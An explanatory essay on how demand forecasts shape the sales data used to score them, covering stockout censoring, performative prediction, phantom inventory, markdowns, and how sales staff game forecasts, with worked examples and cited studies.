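# Feedback loops that hide errors when companies plan by forecasting model

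## From demand forecast to order, and how the forecast is scored

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will want over a given future period. Companies forecast because they must commit money before customers arrive. A supermarket orders bread the night before, a clothing chain books factory time months ahead, and a call center schedules next month's shifts. The forecast is usually based mainly on the company's own sales history. A statistical model, which may range from a moving average in a spreadsheet to a large neural network, finds patterns in past sales (weekday, season, holiday, price) and projects them forward.

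The company then acts on the forecast, which changes the sales data it collects next. A shop that expects low sales orders little stock, and it can't sell more than it has. When somebody later compares the forecast with the sales, the two may match because stock was limited, even if customers wanted to buy more. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain the model.

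Demand is what customers would have bought if the product had been available at the normal price. Sales are what they did buy, which depends on stock, price and display as well as demand. Companies record sales, but hardly any record demand, so a forecast built from sales is a forecast of demand only to the extent that the two match.

### One product, one cycle

In this invented example, a station shop sells packaged sandwiches. On Monday evening, the software uses the past few months of sales to forecast an average of 100 sandwiches for Tuesday, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 20. A person or a rule then turns this forecast into an order. The sandwiches arrive before opening, the till counts the ones customers buy, and staff throw away the rest. The company compares the number sold with the forecast to score the forecast, and the software adds that number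 to the sales history it uses for the next one. From time to time, the company also retrains the model, which means refitting the whole model to the newer data and putting it back into use.

The order should usually not be 100. Suppose the shop pays $1 for a sandwich, charges $5 and bins the leftovers. Every sandwich it is short costs $4 in lost profit, and every sandwich too many costs $1. Call these c_u, the cost of being one unit under, and c_o, the cost of being one unit over. The textbook answer to the problem is the newsvendor rule, which takes its name from a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. The reasoning goes one unit at a time. The q-th sandwich earns c_u if demand D reaches q and loses c_o if it does not, so it is worth ordering as long as

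c_u × P(D ≥ q) ≥ c_o × P(D < q).

Rearranging, the shop should keep adding sandwiches until the probability that the order covers demand reaches

c_u / (c_u + c_o) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

It should order the 80th percentile of demand. If demand follows a bell curve, that is about 0.84 standard deviations above the average, or 117 sandwiches. Ordering 117 instead of 100 cuts the expected daily cost of shortages and waste from about $40 to about $28.

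The extra 17 are safety stock, which a company holds in case demand is higher than expected. For goods that don't spoil, planners commonly set it as a multiple of the typical size of past forecast errors, so the order depends on past errors as well as past sales.

The rule is also intended to let the shop sell out on about one day in five. On those days the till records 117 sales, however many people wanted a sandwich. Demand is then censored, meaning the shop knows only that it was at least 117.

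### How the forecast becomes the plan

In a larger company, more people handle the number. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues) reports that, most commonly, a computer system produces initial forecasts and the company's demand planners then adjust them, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal) describes planners checking the statistical baseline against what sales, marketing and logistics staff know. An override is a change that a person makes to a quantity the system proposed. Many overrides have good reasons, since the software may have no information about next week's promotion or the closed road outside.

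By this stage, forecasts, goals and plans often share one name. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of OTexts' online textbook, says businesses frequently confuse them. A forecast is a prediction, as accurate as the available information allows. A goal, or target, is what the company would like to happen. A plan is a response to both, and the textbook describes planning as working out the actions needed to make the forecasts match the goals. This definition contains a feedback loop, because if planning works, it moves the outcome toward the goal the company chose.

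For the sandwich, the forecast is 100 and the plan is an order of 117. The target might be 125, because the area manager has promised growth. Companies can have good reasons to use one number for all three. *Demand for AI in demand planning*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, explains the principle of "one set of numbers" in sales and operations planning, the regular process in which a company's departments agree on what they will sell and make. Operations and finance work from the same figures, so a general manager who wants to manipulate the demand plan must also change the financial plan. The financial plan is a commitment to more senior executives, which gives the manager a reason to leave the demand plan alone. The drawback is that the forecast becomes a promise, and people work to keep promises. IMD thinks very few companies have achieved a single set of numbers, but it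 also questions whether a highly accurate plan is worth having if a slightly less accurate one better matches the business's ambitions.

Merging the numbers also distorts later scoring. If the shop records only the 117 and labels it "forecast", the forecast will look about 17 too high on an average day, although the original 100 was right. An analyst who lowers it to fix the apparent error will cut the safety stock.

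### How much of the cycle runs without people

This is hard to measure, partly because surveys ask about AI, and an automatic reordering rule doesn't need AI. The broadest count, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), put AI use at around 14% of retail businesses in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of businesses overall. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was 37%. Those figures cover AI in any business function, and the definition of AI in the underlying questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), includes machine learning and predictive analytics. A shop with a machine-learning forecast should therefore answer yes, if whoever fills in the form knows that the software uses machine learning. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and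 found that distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to involve AI. Only about 10% of the businesses responded, but that was still roughly 117,000 businesses.

Large grocers are well ahead of this. *Taking a Practical Approach to Fresh Foods Technology* (Haaf, 2026) reports a survey by FMI, the American food retailers' association, in which about two-thirds of retailers had brought data analytics into activities such as pricing, assortment and replenishment, and nearly a third used AI for them. For fresh food, 44% used some technology in 2025 for inventory and for demand or production planning, and another 19% planned to. The sample was small, with 70 retailers and wholesalers plus the regulatory filings of eight listed companies, but together they represented more than 42,000 stores (Grocery Dive, 2026).

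BARC (2026), a software analyst firm, found that the share of companies using AI for predictive planning and forecasting rose from 11% to 27% in twelve months. Its respondents were probably more inclined than most companies to adopt AI, since 578 of the 804 already used specialized planning software. The survey also covered corporate planning in general, not only stock planning.

Forecasting with no routine human input is much rarer. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organizations would adopt AI-based demand forecasting by 2030, but acknowledged in the full announcement, published by IT Supply Chain (2025), that adoption of "touchless" forecasting "remains limited today". Most wholesale distributors are still exploring or piloting AI, with demand forecasting among their priorities, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census* (2026). IMD found planners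 at large multinationals building their demand plans in Excel, then uploading them to the expensive system meant to replace it. Amazon is unusual in having handed much of its buying to software.

In 2026, most large companies probably have a computer produce the first number and let a person change it, while a minority let that number become an order without anyone checking it. None of these surveys measures how many orders nobody reads, which is the figure we would want. The same feedback loop can occur without full automation, such as when a planner copies last month's average out of a spreadsheet.

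### How the forecast is scored

Suppose the forecast was 100 sandwiches on each of five days and the till recorded sales of 90, 112, 104, 85 and 117. The errors, forecast minus sales, are 10, −12, −4, 15 and −17. Bias is the average of these errors with their signs kept, here −1.6, and shows whether the company tends to forecast too high or too low. Mean absolute error is the average with the signs dropped, here 11.6, and measures how far off a typical forecast is. Companies look at both because an error of 50 too many and an error of 50 too few cancel out in the bias, even though the first can leave unsold sandwiches to throw away.

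The shelf was empty by closing time on the fifth day. If 130 people had wanted a sandwich that day, the forecast's bias measured against demand would be −4.2 and its mean absolute error 14.2, but nobody at the shop can calculate these figures because they don't know how many people wanted one.

Both measures also rest on a bigger assumption, that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This is true enough for the weather. If a meteorologist forecasts 20 millimeters of rain and then measures 5, the difference shows how wrong the forecast was, because the forecast didn't change how much rain fell. But suppose the shop had forecast demand for 60 sandwiches when average demand was 100. The same ordering rule adds 17, so the shop receives 77. On a day when 100 people want a sandwich, it can sell only 77, and the forecast's error is recorded as 17 instead of 40.

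### Forecasts that move what they forecast

The low sandwich forecast is partly self-fulfilling because it helps cause the outcome it predicts. A self-negating forecast prompts action that prevents its predicted outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road becomes busy.

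Useful forecasts are often self-negating, meaning that they prompt action that keeps them from coming true, and this makes them hard to score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend resources on helping them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. Similarly, a retailer may forecast a weak week, run a promotion in response, and then have normal sales. The record shows an error, although the forecast may have been right about what sales would have been without the promotion.

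Economists were already arguing about this in 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, claimed that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount it, his reason was that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. He thought this made forecasting social events different from forecasting natural ones.

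The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) reproduces his definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" evokes new behavior that makes the false belief come true. In the standard example, depositors who believe a sound bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Forecasters usually use the term more broadly, since a prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts without having been false to begin with. The sandwich forecast of 60 fits Merton's narrower definition.

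In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to the pessimists by asking whether a public forecast could change events and still come true. Let ŷ be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(ŷ) the outcome after people react to it. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, R(ŷ) − ŷ must equal zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true.

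Simon wrote about elections, and an example with invented figures shows how his result works. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a fifth of a point to the underdog for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate gets 58%, but a published forecast of 58.3% matches the vote.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that a forecast can stay correct when people react to it. It also mentions critics who think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies. For example, if every driver obeys an app that labels a road either clear or jammed, they will fill the road when it is labelled clear and avoid it when it is labelled jammed, so either label will be wrong.

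Customers never hear of the shop's sandwich forecast, but it still affects sales because the shop acts on it. Grunberg and Modigliani's further assumption, that an unpublished forecast has no effect on events, therefore doesn't carry over to a company.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the standard methods of statistics and machine learning assume that the model does not affect the process generating the data. Perdomo and colleagues built this effect into the mathematics of machine learning only in 2020, under the name performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. In that theory, the influence comes from many individual predictions, not from one national forecast. This is much closer to the situation of a retailer with a separate forecast for every product in every shop.

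The newer work also makes the 1954 result look less comforting. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of predictions that exactly match the distribution of the outcomes that follow them but explain none of the variation in those outcomes. A company that checked such a forecast against its own sales would find no bias to correct.

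## Stockouts hide the demand that would expose a low forecast

A company can most easily end up with a low forecast without noticing by repeatedly running out of stock. During a stockout, a product is unavailable, so further demand for it goes unrecorded.

If D is demand and q is the number ordered, a shop records

S = min(D, q),

which is the smaller of the two. On a day with leftovers, sales equal demand. On a day without any, demand is censored, as it was when the station shop sold all 117 of its sandwiches. This makes a low forecast much harder to catch than a high one. After a high forecast, staff can count the unsold sandwiches at closing time. After a low one, there is nothing to count.

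For a long time, inventory theory mostly assumed that managers could see demand even when stock ran out. Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, describe studies from 1959 to 1990 in which a manager starts out knowing little about demand and gradually learns by observing all of it, including demand that goes unmet. A real manager often sees only sales, which depend on the manager's own earlier orders.

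### A worse forecast with a better score

Suppose daily demand for a product is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units, so it averages 100. Each day the company orders exactly what it forecasts, and each night it throws away the leftovers. Once a month, it replaces the forecast with that month's average daily sales.

It starts with a forecast of 100, which is correct. On low days it sells 80. On high days it sells 100, because that is all it has. Sales average 90, so by the company's records the forecast was 10 too high, and the new forecast is 90. The next month it sells 80 or 90 a day, which averages 85, and the forecast drops again. If f is the current forecast, and lies between 80 and 120, the next one is

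(80 + f) / 2,

so each update closes half of the remaining gap to 80.

| Forecast and order | Average sales | Average recorded error | Average lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 82.5 | 81.25 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 80 (where it settles) | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The last two columns always add up to 20. Any forecast f between 80 and 120 misses true demand by f − 80 on low days and by 120 − f on high days, which averages 20 wherever f lies. The miss consists of leftovers on low days and lost sales, which nobody records, on high days. Lowering the forecast therefore leaves the average miss unchanged but moves the error from days when the company can measure it to days when it can't. Meanwhile, the forecast's bias against demand has gone from 0 to −20.

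The sales data can't push this forecast back up. The company orders the forecast amount and can't sell more than it orders, so average sales can't exceed the forecast. A month in which demand was 120 every day would leave the forecast unchanged, while a month with more low days than usual would lower it faster. At a forecast of 80, the company sells out every day, which is a clue that the forecast is too low. A report on forecast accuracy would omit the sellouts and show an error of zero.

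### How much safety stock helps

Suppose the company now adds a safety stock of b, so that it orders f + b. As long as the order is below 120, sales average (80 + f + b) / 2. The forecast stops moving when this equals f, which happens at

f = 80 + b.

With b = 10, a forecast that starts at 100 falls to 95, then 92.5, and settles at 90, where the company orders 100. It then sells 80 or 100 a day. Those sales average 90, so an analyst who compares the forecast with sales will find no bias. But the forecast is 10 below average demand, and the company turns away 20 customers on every high-demand day.

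With a safety stock of b = 20, the formula gives a forecast of 100 and an order of 120, which covers the busiest day. The till now records all demand, so the forecast is right. A larger b gives the same forecast and more waste. A safety stock of 20 would also correct a forecast that had already fallen to 80. The company would order 100 and record average sales of 90, and the forecast would rise toward 100 in the same halving steps.

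For any pattern of demand, a forecast that settles in this way is below average demand by exactly the average number of lost sales, even though its recorded bias is zero. Real demand seldom has a hard maximum like 120, so some shortfall usually remains, though it is small if stockouts are rare.

This assumes that b stays fixed. Companies often calculate safety stock from past variation in sales, which stockouts also reduce because they cap sales on the busiest days. The station shop ordered 117 sandwiches, intending to sell out on 20% of days. If it keeps recalculating the average and standard deviation from its sales and adding 0.84 standard deviations to the average, its forecast settles at about 95 and its order at about 106. It then sells out on about 37% of days.

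Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, found a bigger gap when they simulated a year of daily orders using exponential smoothing, a common method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. When the simulated company aimed to avoid a stockout on 80% of days, it did so on only 50.9%. Aiming for 90% produced 76.0%, and aiming for 99% produced 97.4%, so companies with lower targets missed them by more.

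At the 80% target, the ordinary forecast led to 3,522 lost sales over the year, compared with 639 for a version that adjusted statistically for the demand hidden by stockouts. But it also left less unsold stock, 1,596 units compared with 2,914. A company that tracked unsold stock but not lost sales would have preferred the worse forecast. Pedregal and Trapero don't think a real business would let the forecast get this bad, since any inventory manager would correct it. They are probably right about the extreme cases, though store managers sometimes respond to a stockout by cutting the next order.

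### Prediction-induced censoring

The same thing can happen with computing capacity. A cloud operator that sets aside too few processors for a service may see that they are all busy but not how many more the service's users wanted. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) uses "prediction-induced censoring" for any case in which the forecaster's decisions determine which demand it observes.

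Their Proposition 1 concerns a company that tries to be more careful than the one in the 80-or-120 example. It ignores periods in which capacity ran out, since it knows those figures are too low, and it mixes the remaining recent data with older data that show demand in full. Let A be the capacity provided and ρ the weight on recent data, which is above 0 and at most 1. The company's estimate of average demand is then

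m(A) = (1 − ρ) E[D] + ρ E[D | D ≤ A],

where E[D] is true average demand and E[D | D ≤ A] is average demand over the periods when capacity was sufficient. The proposition states that if demand ever exceeds A, this estimate is too low.

The proof is short. True average demand is a weighted average of two figures, demand in periods when capacity was sufficient and demand in periods when it was not. The second figure must be higher, because every value in it is above A and every value in the first is at most A. The overall average therefore lies above E[D | D ≤ A]. Call the difference Δ, which is positive. Substituting E[D] − Δ for E[D | D ≤ A] gives

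m(A) = E[D] − ρΔ.

If the company starts with capacity equal to the true average demand, its next estimate will be ρΔ lower, and it will cut capacity if it follows that estimate.

Discarding sold-out days can make the forecast error worse. If demand is either 80 or 120 and a company orders 100, it has leftovers only on days when demand is 80. Averaging just those days would lower its forecast from 100 to 80 in one step, compared with 90 if it kept all its sales figures.

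Keeping older data in the estimate slows the fall and can stop it. If half the weight stays on a period when the company saw all demand, the estimate in this example falls to 90 and stays there. The proposition therefore shows that the forecast is pushed down from the right answer, but not that it always collapses. How far it falls depends on how long the company keeps using the old data, and most companies have good reason to drop data as it ages.

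Chen and colleagues also built a system meant to escape the loop, called PIC-RL, and evaluated it on three records from Alibaba's cloud service. The first covered 31 days of requests by product-recommendation services for GPUs, the processors that run AI models. The second covered 23 hours of GPU memory use by an image-generation service. The third contained the same data as the second, plus measurements of how busy the GPUs were. The researchers trained the system on the first 60% of each record, validated it on the next 20% and tested it on the final 20%, which is about four and a half hours for the image service.

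When capacity runs out, PIC-RL estimates how much demand it probably missed and adds a penalty for it. The penalty grows with each consecutive shortage to push the system to provide more capacity. A faster correction raises capacity after any shortage and lowers it after any excess. The researchers penalized each unit of shortage twice as heavily as a unit of excess.

They compared it with nine alternatives, including three neural forecasting models and Autopilot, Google's rule-based method for adjusting computing capacity. PIC-RL tracked demand most closely on all three records. The cost results were closer. PIC-RL had the lowest total cost on the recommendation record, at 22.8 against 25.3 for the next best, and narrowly the lowest on the plain image-service record, at 2.4 against 2.5. On the version with extra measurements, its cost was 5.4, higher than the 4.3 for a system using Informer,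 one of the neural forecasters. The abstract mentions a reduction in service degradation of up to 50%, but the results tables report only tracking error and cost.

Most of these comparisons reveal little about the effect of censoring, because seven of the nine alternatives replaced one or more parts of PIC-RL and kept the rest. The Informer version, for example, kept all the parts of PIC-RL used to learn from shortages. Chen and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing the estimated cost of missed demand and leaving everything else in place. Average tracking error rose by 55% to 115%, and total cost by 24% to 58%. SPO+, a method that assumes all demand is observed, had costs more than twice PIC-RL's on the recommendation record and more than four times PIC-RL's on the others.

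The feedback in these tests was simulated. The researchers had the full record of demand, and at each step they hid whatever exceeded the capacity the system had chosen. This let them measure errors that a real operator couldn't, but the simulation left out what users do when a service turns them away, such as trying again or leaving for good. They also capped demand at the highest level in the training data, which removed the biggest surprises. A service can't use more GPU memory than the operator has installed, so Alibaba's own capacity may have limited the image service's recorded demand, which the tests treated as true.

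### Stockouts in real grocery data

The best evidence from a real company of how much stockouts distort a forecast comes from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer. It delivers fresh food within about 30 minutes from small warehouses, which it calls stores, each serving the surrounding three kilometers. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides three months of Dingdong's hourly sales from 2024, covering 863 products in 898 stores, and shows whether each product was in stock each hour.

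Dingdong's stockout rate was usually below 2% after the 6 a.m. restock, then climbed through the day to a peak of 26% at 8 p.m. Weekday demand peaked at 9 a.m. and again at 4 p.m., when people shopped for dinner, so some later shoppers found the items they wanted sold out. Rain and deep discounts also raised the stockout rate because they brought in more orders than the stores had prepared for. Data on demand were therefore most likely to be missing when demand was unusually strong.

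Wang and colleagues trained three forecasting methods on the raw sales. Forecasts from a neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer were 7.37% too low overall, 11.46% too low for fast-selling products and 1.72% too low for slow sellers. A simpler method, which averaged sales from similar past days, was 10.5% too low overall. The researchers then replaced the sales figures for out-of-stock hours with estimates of demand. Overall, the neural network's forecasts were then the most accurate of the three and between 0.6% and 2.8% too high.

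The researchers scored the forecasts only on periods without stockouts, because they could see demand only in those periods. Demand was probably lower than average then, for the same reason that it is lower on days with leftovers in Proposition 1. The forecasts were too low even for those periods, so the shortfall across all periods may well have been larger than 7.37%. However, the experiment covered only one round of training on one set of sales. Wang and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which low forecasts cause further stockouts, but they didn't measure one.

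They also point out that the best-known public datasets for retail forecasting, including the Walmart sales data used in the large M5 forecasting competition, have no stockout labels. A zero in such data can mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. Researchers who compare methods on these datasets learn which one best predicts sales, so a method that reproduces the effects of past stockouts may score well.

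Hourly labels like Dingdong's are valuable partly because a stockout is hard to spot in weekly sales totals. Wang and colleagues estimate that these totals typically fall by only about 10% when a product is out of stock for a day. But any errors in a company's stock records carry over to labels based on them.

### Phantom inventory

Supermarket stock records are often wrong because the computer calculates them by taking yesterday's figure, adding deliveries and subtracting sales. A stolen pack of razor blades stays in the record, as does a damaged item that staff throw away without logging it. If a cashier scans one flavor of yogurt four times for a customer buying four different flavors, the other three stay in the record too. Stock that appears in the record but isn't available to sell is called phantom inventory.

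Undetected theft can stop a product from selling altogether. Suppose the system reorders a product when its recorded stock falls to 41, and thieves have taken 42 units since the last count. When a customer buys the last unit on the shelf, the record still shows 42. With nothing left to sell, the record stays at 42 and the system doesn't reorder. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, call this a replenishment freeze. It lasts until somebody counts the stock or notices the empty shelf.

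One simulation covered a year of sales for a product with average demand of 10 a day, a reorder point of 41 and a three-day wait for deliveries. With no theft, the shop lost 0.5% of demand to stockouts, as planned. When one item was stolen for every 100 that customers wanted, it lost 17%. At 2.4 items per 100, it lost more than half. The thefts first use up the safety stock, so for months nothing seems wrong. Then the shelf starts to run empty before each delivery, for longer each time. At higher rates of theft, the orders eventually stop.

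A 1% loss is a reasonable assumption, since a survey of European retailers that Kang and Gershwin cite put unexplained losses at about that share of sales. The simulation is extreme in assuming that nobody corrects the record for a whole year. Counting the stock once every six months improved the results dramatically. Faster deliveries made the problem worse, because a shop with instant delivery needs little safety stock. In that case, the same 1% loss left about three-quarters of demand unmet.

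Store audits confirm that inaccurate inventory records are normal. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of an American retailer with a physical count and found that 65% were wrong. The average gap was five units, or about a third of what was on the shelf. Differences between stores explained only 2.7% of the variation in these errors, compared with 26.4% for differences between product categories, so a few badly run stores can't account for the errors. At the global retailer that Kang and Gershwin studied, 51% of records were exactly right in the average store, and no more than 75% were in the best store.

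Only some of these errors cause empty shelves, because when a record shows too little stock, the shop orders more than it needs. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found that in 11 stores of a large British supermarket chain, 39.4% of records showed too much stock, 25.3% showed too little and 35.3% were right.

Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. DeHoratius and Raman ran a simulation with their data and estimated the loss at about 1% of a retailer's sales, which they thought was a lower bound. Rekik and colleagues ran a field test with two similar stores, both last counted about six months earlier. They had one store counted in full and compared sales at both for two months before and after. After the records were corrected, sales at the counted store rose 11% relative to the other.

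Comparing one store with one other is weak evidence for a figure that large, since anything else that happened near either store would affect the comparison. The counted store was also unusual because it had a self-service rate of 68%, while the other ten stores in the study ranged from 28% to 49%, and the chain treats heavy self-service as a reason to count more often. The result is more convincing because the whole gain came from products whose records had shown too much stock, whereas a local change such as a new office block would have raised sales of everything. The 11% probably overstates what an average store would gain, but correcting these records does seem to raise sales.

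Phantom inventory is worse for a forecast than an ordinary stockout. An analyst who sees a correct record of zero stock knows which sales figures to distrust. But if the record shows 42 units in stock when the shelf is empty, the sales data look complete, and the analyst would naturally conclude that customers have lost interest. Forecasting software that treats zero sales as zero demand will lower its forecast to zero, which then matches sales perfectly. Statistical corrections for stockouts don't help, because they use the same inventory record to identify stockouts.

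A day with no sales strongly suggests an empty shelf if the product normally sells ten a day, and Kang and Gershwin tested a rule that resets the stock record to zero whenever that happens. But a week without sales is ordinary for a product that sells twice a month, so the rule would make the shop order stock it already has. It is hard to choose how many days without sales should trigger the rule for such a product.

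### Companies that record unmet requests

Whether a company has this problem depends on what happens to a customer it can't serve. Pedregal and Trapero distinguish lost sales, where unmet demand usually goes unrecorded, from backorders, where the customer places the order anyway and waits. A manufacturer that builds to order, or a parts distributor whose customers send in written orders, has the full request on file even if it ships nothing that week, so it can compare its forecast with what customers asked for. A cloud service that logs or queues the requests it can't handle can make a similar comparison.

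Some companies know when they ran out but not how many customers they missed. A baker who sees the last loaf sell at 11 a.m. learns more about demand than one who only finds an empty shelf at closing time. Lugosi and colleagues cite studies that compare these levels of information and find that each additional level can improve ordering decisions.

Stockouts hide demand from online sellers too. Dingdong takes all its orders through a computer system, but Wang and colleagues still had to estimate what customers would have bought in the hours when a product was unavailable. A website can log searches for a sold-out item, but not every search would have become a purchase, and if the site hides sold-out items, many customers will never search for them. Backorders are also an imperfect measure, because they leave out customers who won't wait and count some demand more than once when buyers place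 the same order with several suppliers and later cancel all but one.

Recording unmet requests seems to be worth some expense. According to Lugosi and colleagues, earlier research found that a company loses roughly ten times as much from not seeing its lost sales as from ordering with only the current day's profit in mind, although neither loss was very large. But they prove that a company that sees only its sales can, over a long enough period, do almost as well as if it had chosen the best single order quantity in advance. It must vary its orders at random to do this, sometimes deliberately buying more than it expects to sell.

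## Discounts and sales targets can make a high forecast come true

A company can learn from extra stock how much customers want, but only if it lets some of that stock go unsold. A sandwich shop has little choice, since it throws out its leftovers each night. A shop with too many coats can cut the price, move them to the front window or advertise them until they are gone. Its sales then rise toward the forecast, and no coats are left over to show that the forecast was too high.

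Suppose a clothing chain forecasts that it will sell 1,000 coats this winter, and orders 1,000. Each coat costs the chain $30 and has a normal price of $50, at which customers want only 700. In January the chain marks the remaining 300 down to $25, and they all sell. The forecast was 1,000 and sales were 1,000, so the recorded error is zero. Gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of the goods, is

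700 × $50 + 300 × $25 − 1,000 × $30 = $12,500.

An order of 700 would have earned 700 × ($50 − $30) = $14,000. The chain lost $5 on each of the 300 extra coats, or $1,500 in all. Other orders would have scored just as well:

| Forecast and order | Sold at $50 | Sold at $25 | Recorded error | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 | $35,000 | $14,000 |
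| 850 | 700 | 150 | 0 | $38,750 | $13,250 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0 | $42,500 | $12,500 |

A stockout makes the forecast of 500 come true, and markdowns do the same for 850 and 1,000. Revenue is highest at 1,000, so a manager judged on revenue and forecast accuracy would prefer that forecast to the correct one.

In this example, the forecast error can stay hidden without anyone trying to hide it. Once the chain owned 1,000 coats, marking them down was the right decision, because throwing away the last 300 would have left a margin of only $5,000. If the surplus had sold at $35, above its cost, the extra 300 coats would even have added $1,500 to the margin, but 1,000 would still have been a poor forecast of demand at $50.

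Customers also learn to wait when markdowns are regular. *Does Adding Inventory Increase Sales?* (Cachon, Gallino and Olivares, 2017) cites a study of a clothing retailer whose customers waited for end-of-season discounts. That study estimated that carrying less stock would reduce the retailer's sales but might raise its profit, because more items would sell at full price. If 100 of the 700 full-price customers had waited for the January sale, the coat chain's margin would have fallen to $10,000. An analyst who then counted only full-price sales would put demand at 600, which is too low.

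### When more stock raises sales

A large order can raise sales even before any discount. Shoppers are more likely to notice a full table of sweaters than two on a rail, and some will take the larger display as a sign that the sweater is popular. In *Estimating and Optimizing the Impact of Inventory on Consumer Choices*, Boada-Collado and Martínez-de-Albéniz (2020) measured the effect using a large fashion retailer's daily records of store visitors, stock and sales. A 1% increase in a store's stock of a product raised its sales by 0.62% on average. The effect held even where stockouts were very rare, so it didn't come only from avoiding empty shelves.

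If that average applies, a store that forecasts 10% too high and therefore holds 10% more stock will sell about 6% more. The recorded error will then be less than half of the original error, even without discounts. The right forecast is also harder to identify, because demand at the normal price depends on how much stock the store displays. A forecast for such a product is therefore incomplete without the stock level it assumes.

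*Store inventory can affect demand* (Koschat, 2008) reports a market study for a major American magazine publisher in which cutting the stock of one magazine could lower demand for it and raise demand for a competitor. If a shop wrongly expects readers to switch to a competing magazine and stocks fewer copies of the first, it may cause some of them to switch.

Stock and sales also rise together because companies send more stock to places where they expect to sell more. Boada-Collado and Martínez-de-Albéniz adjusted for differences between stores and products, for the season and for promotions, but such adjustments can miss something. Cachon and colleagues had a cleaner test. They collected six months of daily stock and sales data, from 2006 and 2007, for 1,289 General Motors dealers in seven states, and used extreme weather at the factories to isolate changes in stock that the dealers hadn't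 chosen. A snowstorm at a plant in Michigan may change the number of cars on a lot in Texas, but it doesn't affect demand for them there.

An extra car raised a dealer's sales if it was a version the dealer lacked, such as a four-door among two-doors, but lowered them if that version was already on the lot. Given how General Motors distributed its cars, adding stock reduced sales overall. One possible reason is that a buyer who sees several identical cars feels free to keep looking elsewhere and may not come back.

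More stock doesn't always help a high forecast come true. A surplus of cars may put buyers off, making the forecast look less accurate than it was. The evidence that extra stock increases sales is stronger for clothes and magazines, which people often buy because they happened to see them.

### Forecasts used as sales targets

A sales team whose target is the forecast can offer discounts, push the product harder, or persuade a customer to take next month's order now. These tactics bring this month's sales up to the forecast but reduce next month's.

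Staff can also distort the forecast. SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014) describes seven ways, from a list by John Mello. "Enforcing" means keeping the forecast in line with the company's goals while expecting to sell less. Salespeople who fear running short may forecast too much to secure more product ("hedging"), while others forecast too little to get an easy quota ("sandbagging"). In "filtering", planners who know demand exceeds supply set the forecast equal to the supply. The company then sells everything it has, and the forecast is scored as 100% accurate.

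The list doesn't show how common these games are, but there are measurements from individual companies. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, examined four products at a global drug company over 48 months and found that forecasts made three months ahead were on average 16.2% too high. The sales staff expected higher forecasts to increase production, which would make the products easier to get and raise sales and their bonuses. Their exaggeration had limits, and their forecasts still rose and fell with demand. A standard economic model of people who care only about their expected pay predicts that such forecasts would contain no information.

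In this case the error stayed visible, perhaps because patients don't take more medicine when the warehouse is full. Inflated forecasts are harder to spot where the sales team can also influence the sales figures.

Oliva and Watson (2009), in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, studied a consumer electronics company that tried to correct for departmental bias. They separate intentional bias, which comes from incentives and power, from unintentional bias, which comes from gaps in a department's knowledge or procedures. According to the business school INSEAD, which calls the company Leitax, sales, operations and finance had each produced their own forecast. Under the new process, the departments pooled their information and each made a forecast from it. An independent team then combined the three forecasts, giving more weight to departments that had been more accurate.

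Forecast accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million. Inventory turns, the number of times a year the company sells through its stock, rose from 12 to 26. Multiplying stock by turns gives roughly $660 million of goods a year before the change and $600 million after, so the company seems to have done a similar amount of business with less than half the stock, which a better forecast would allow. This is stronger evidence of better forecasting than the accuracy figure alone, which heavy discounting could also have improved. But the comparison is before and after at one company, and other changes may have contributed.

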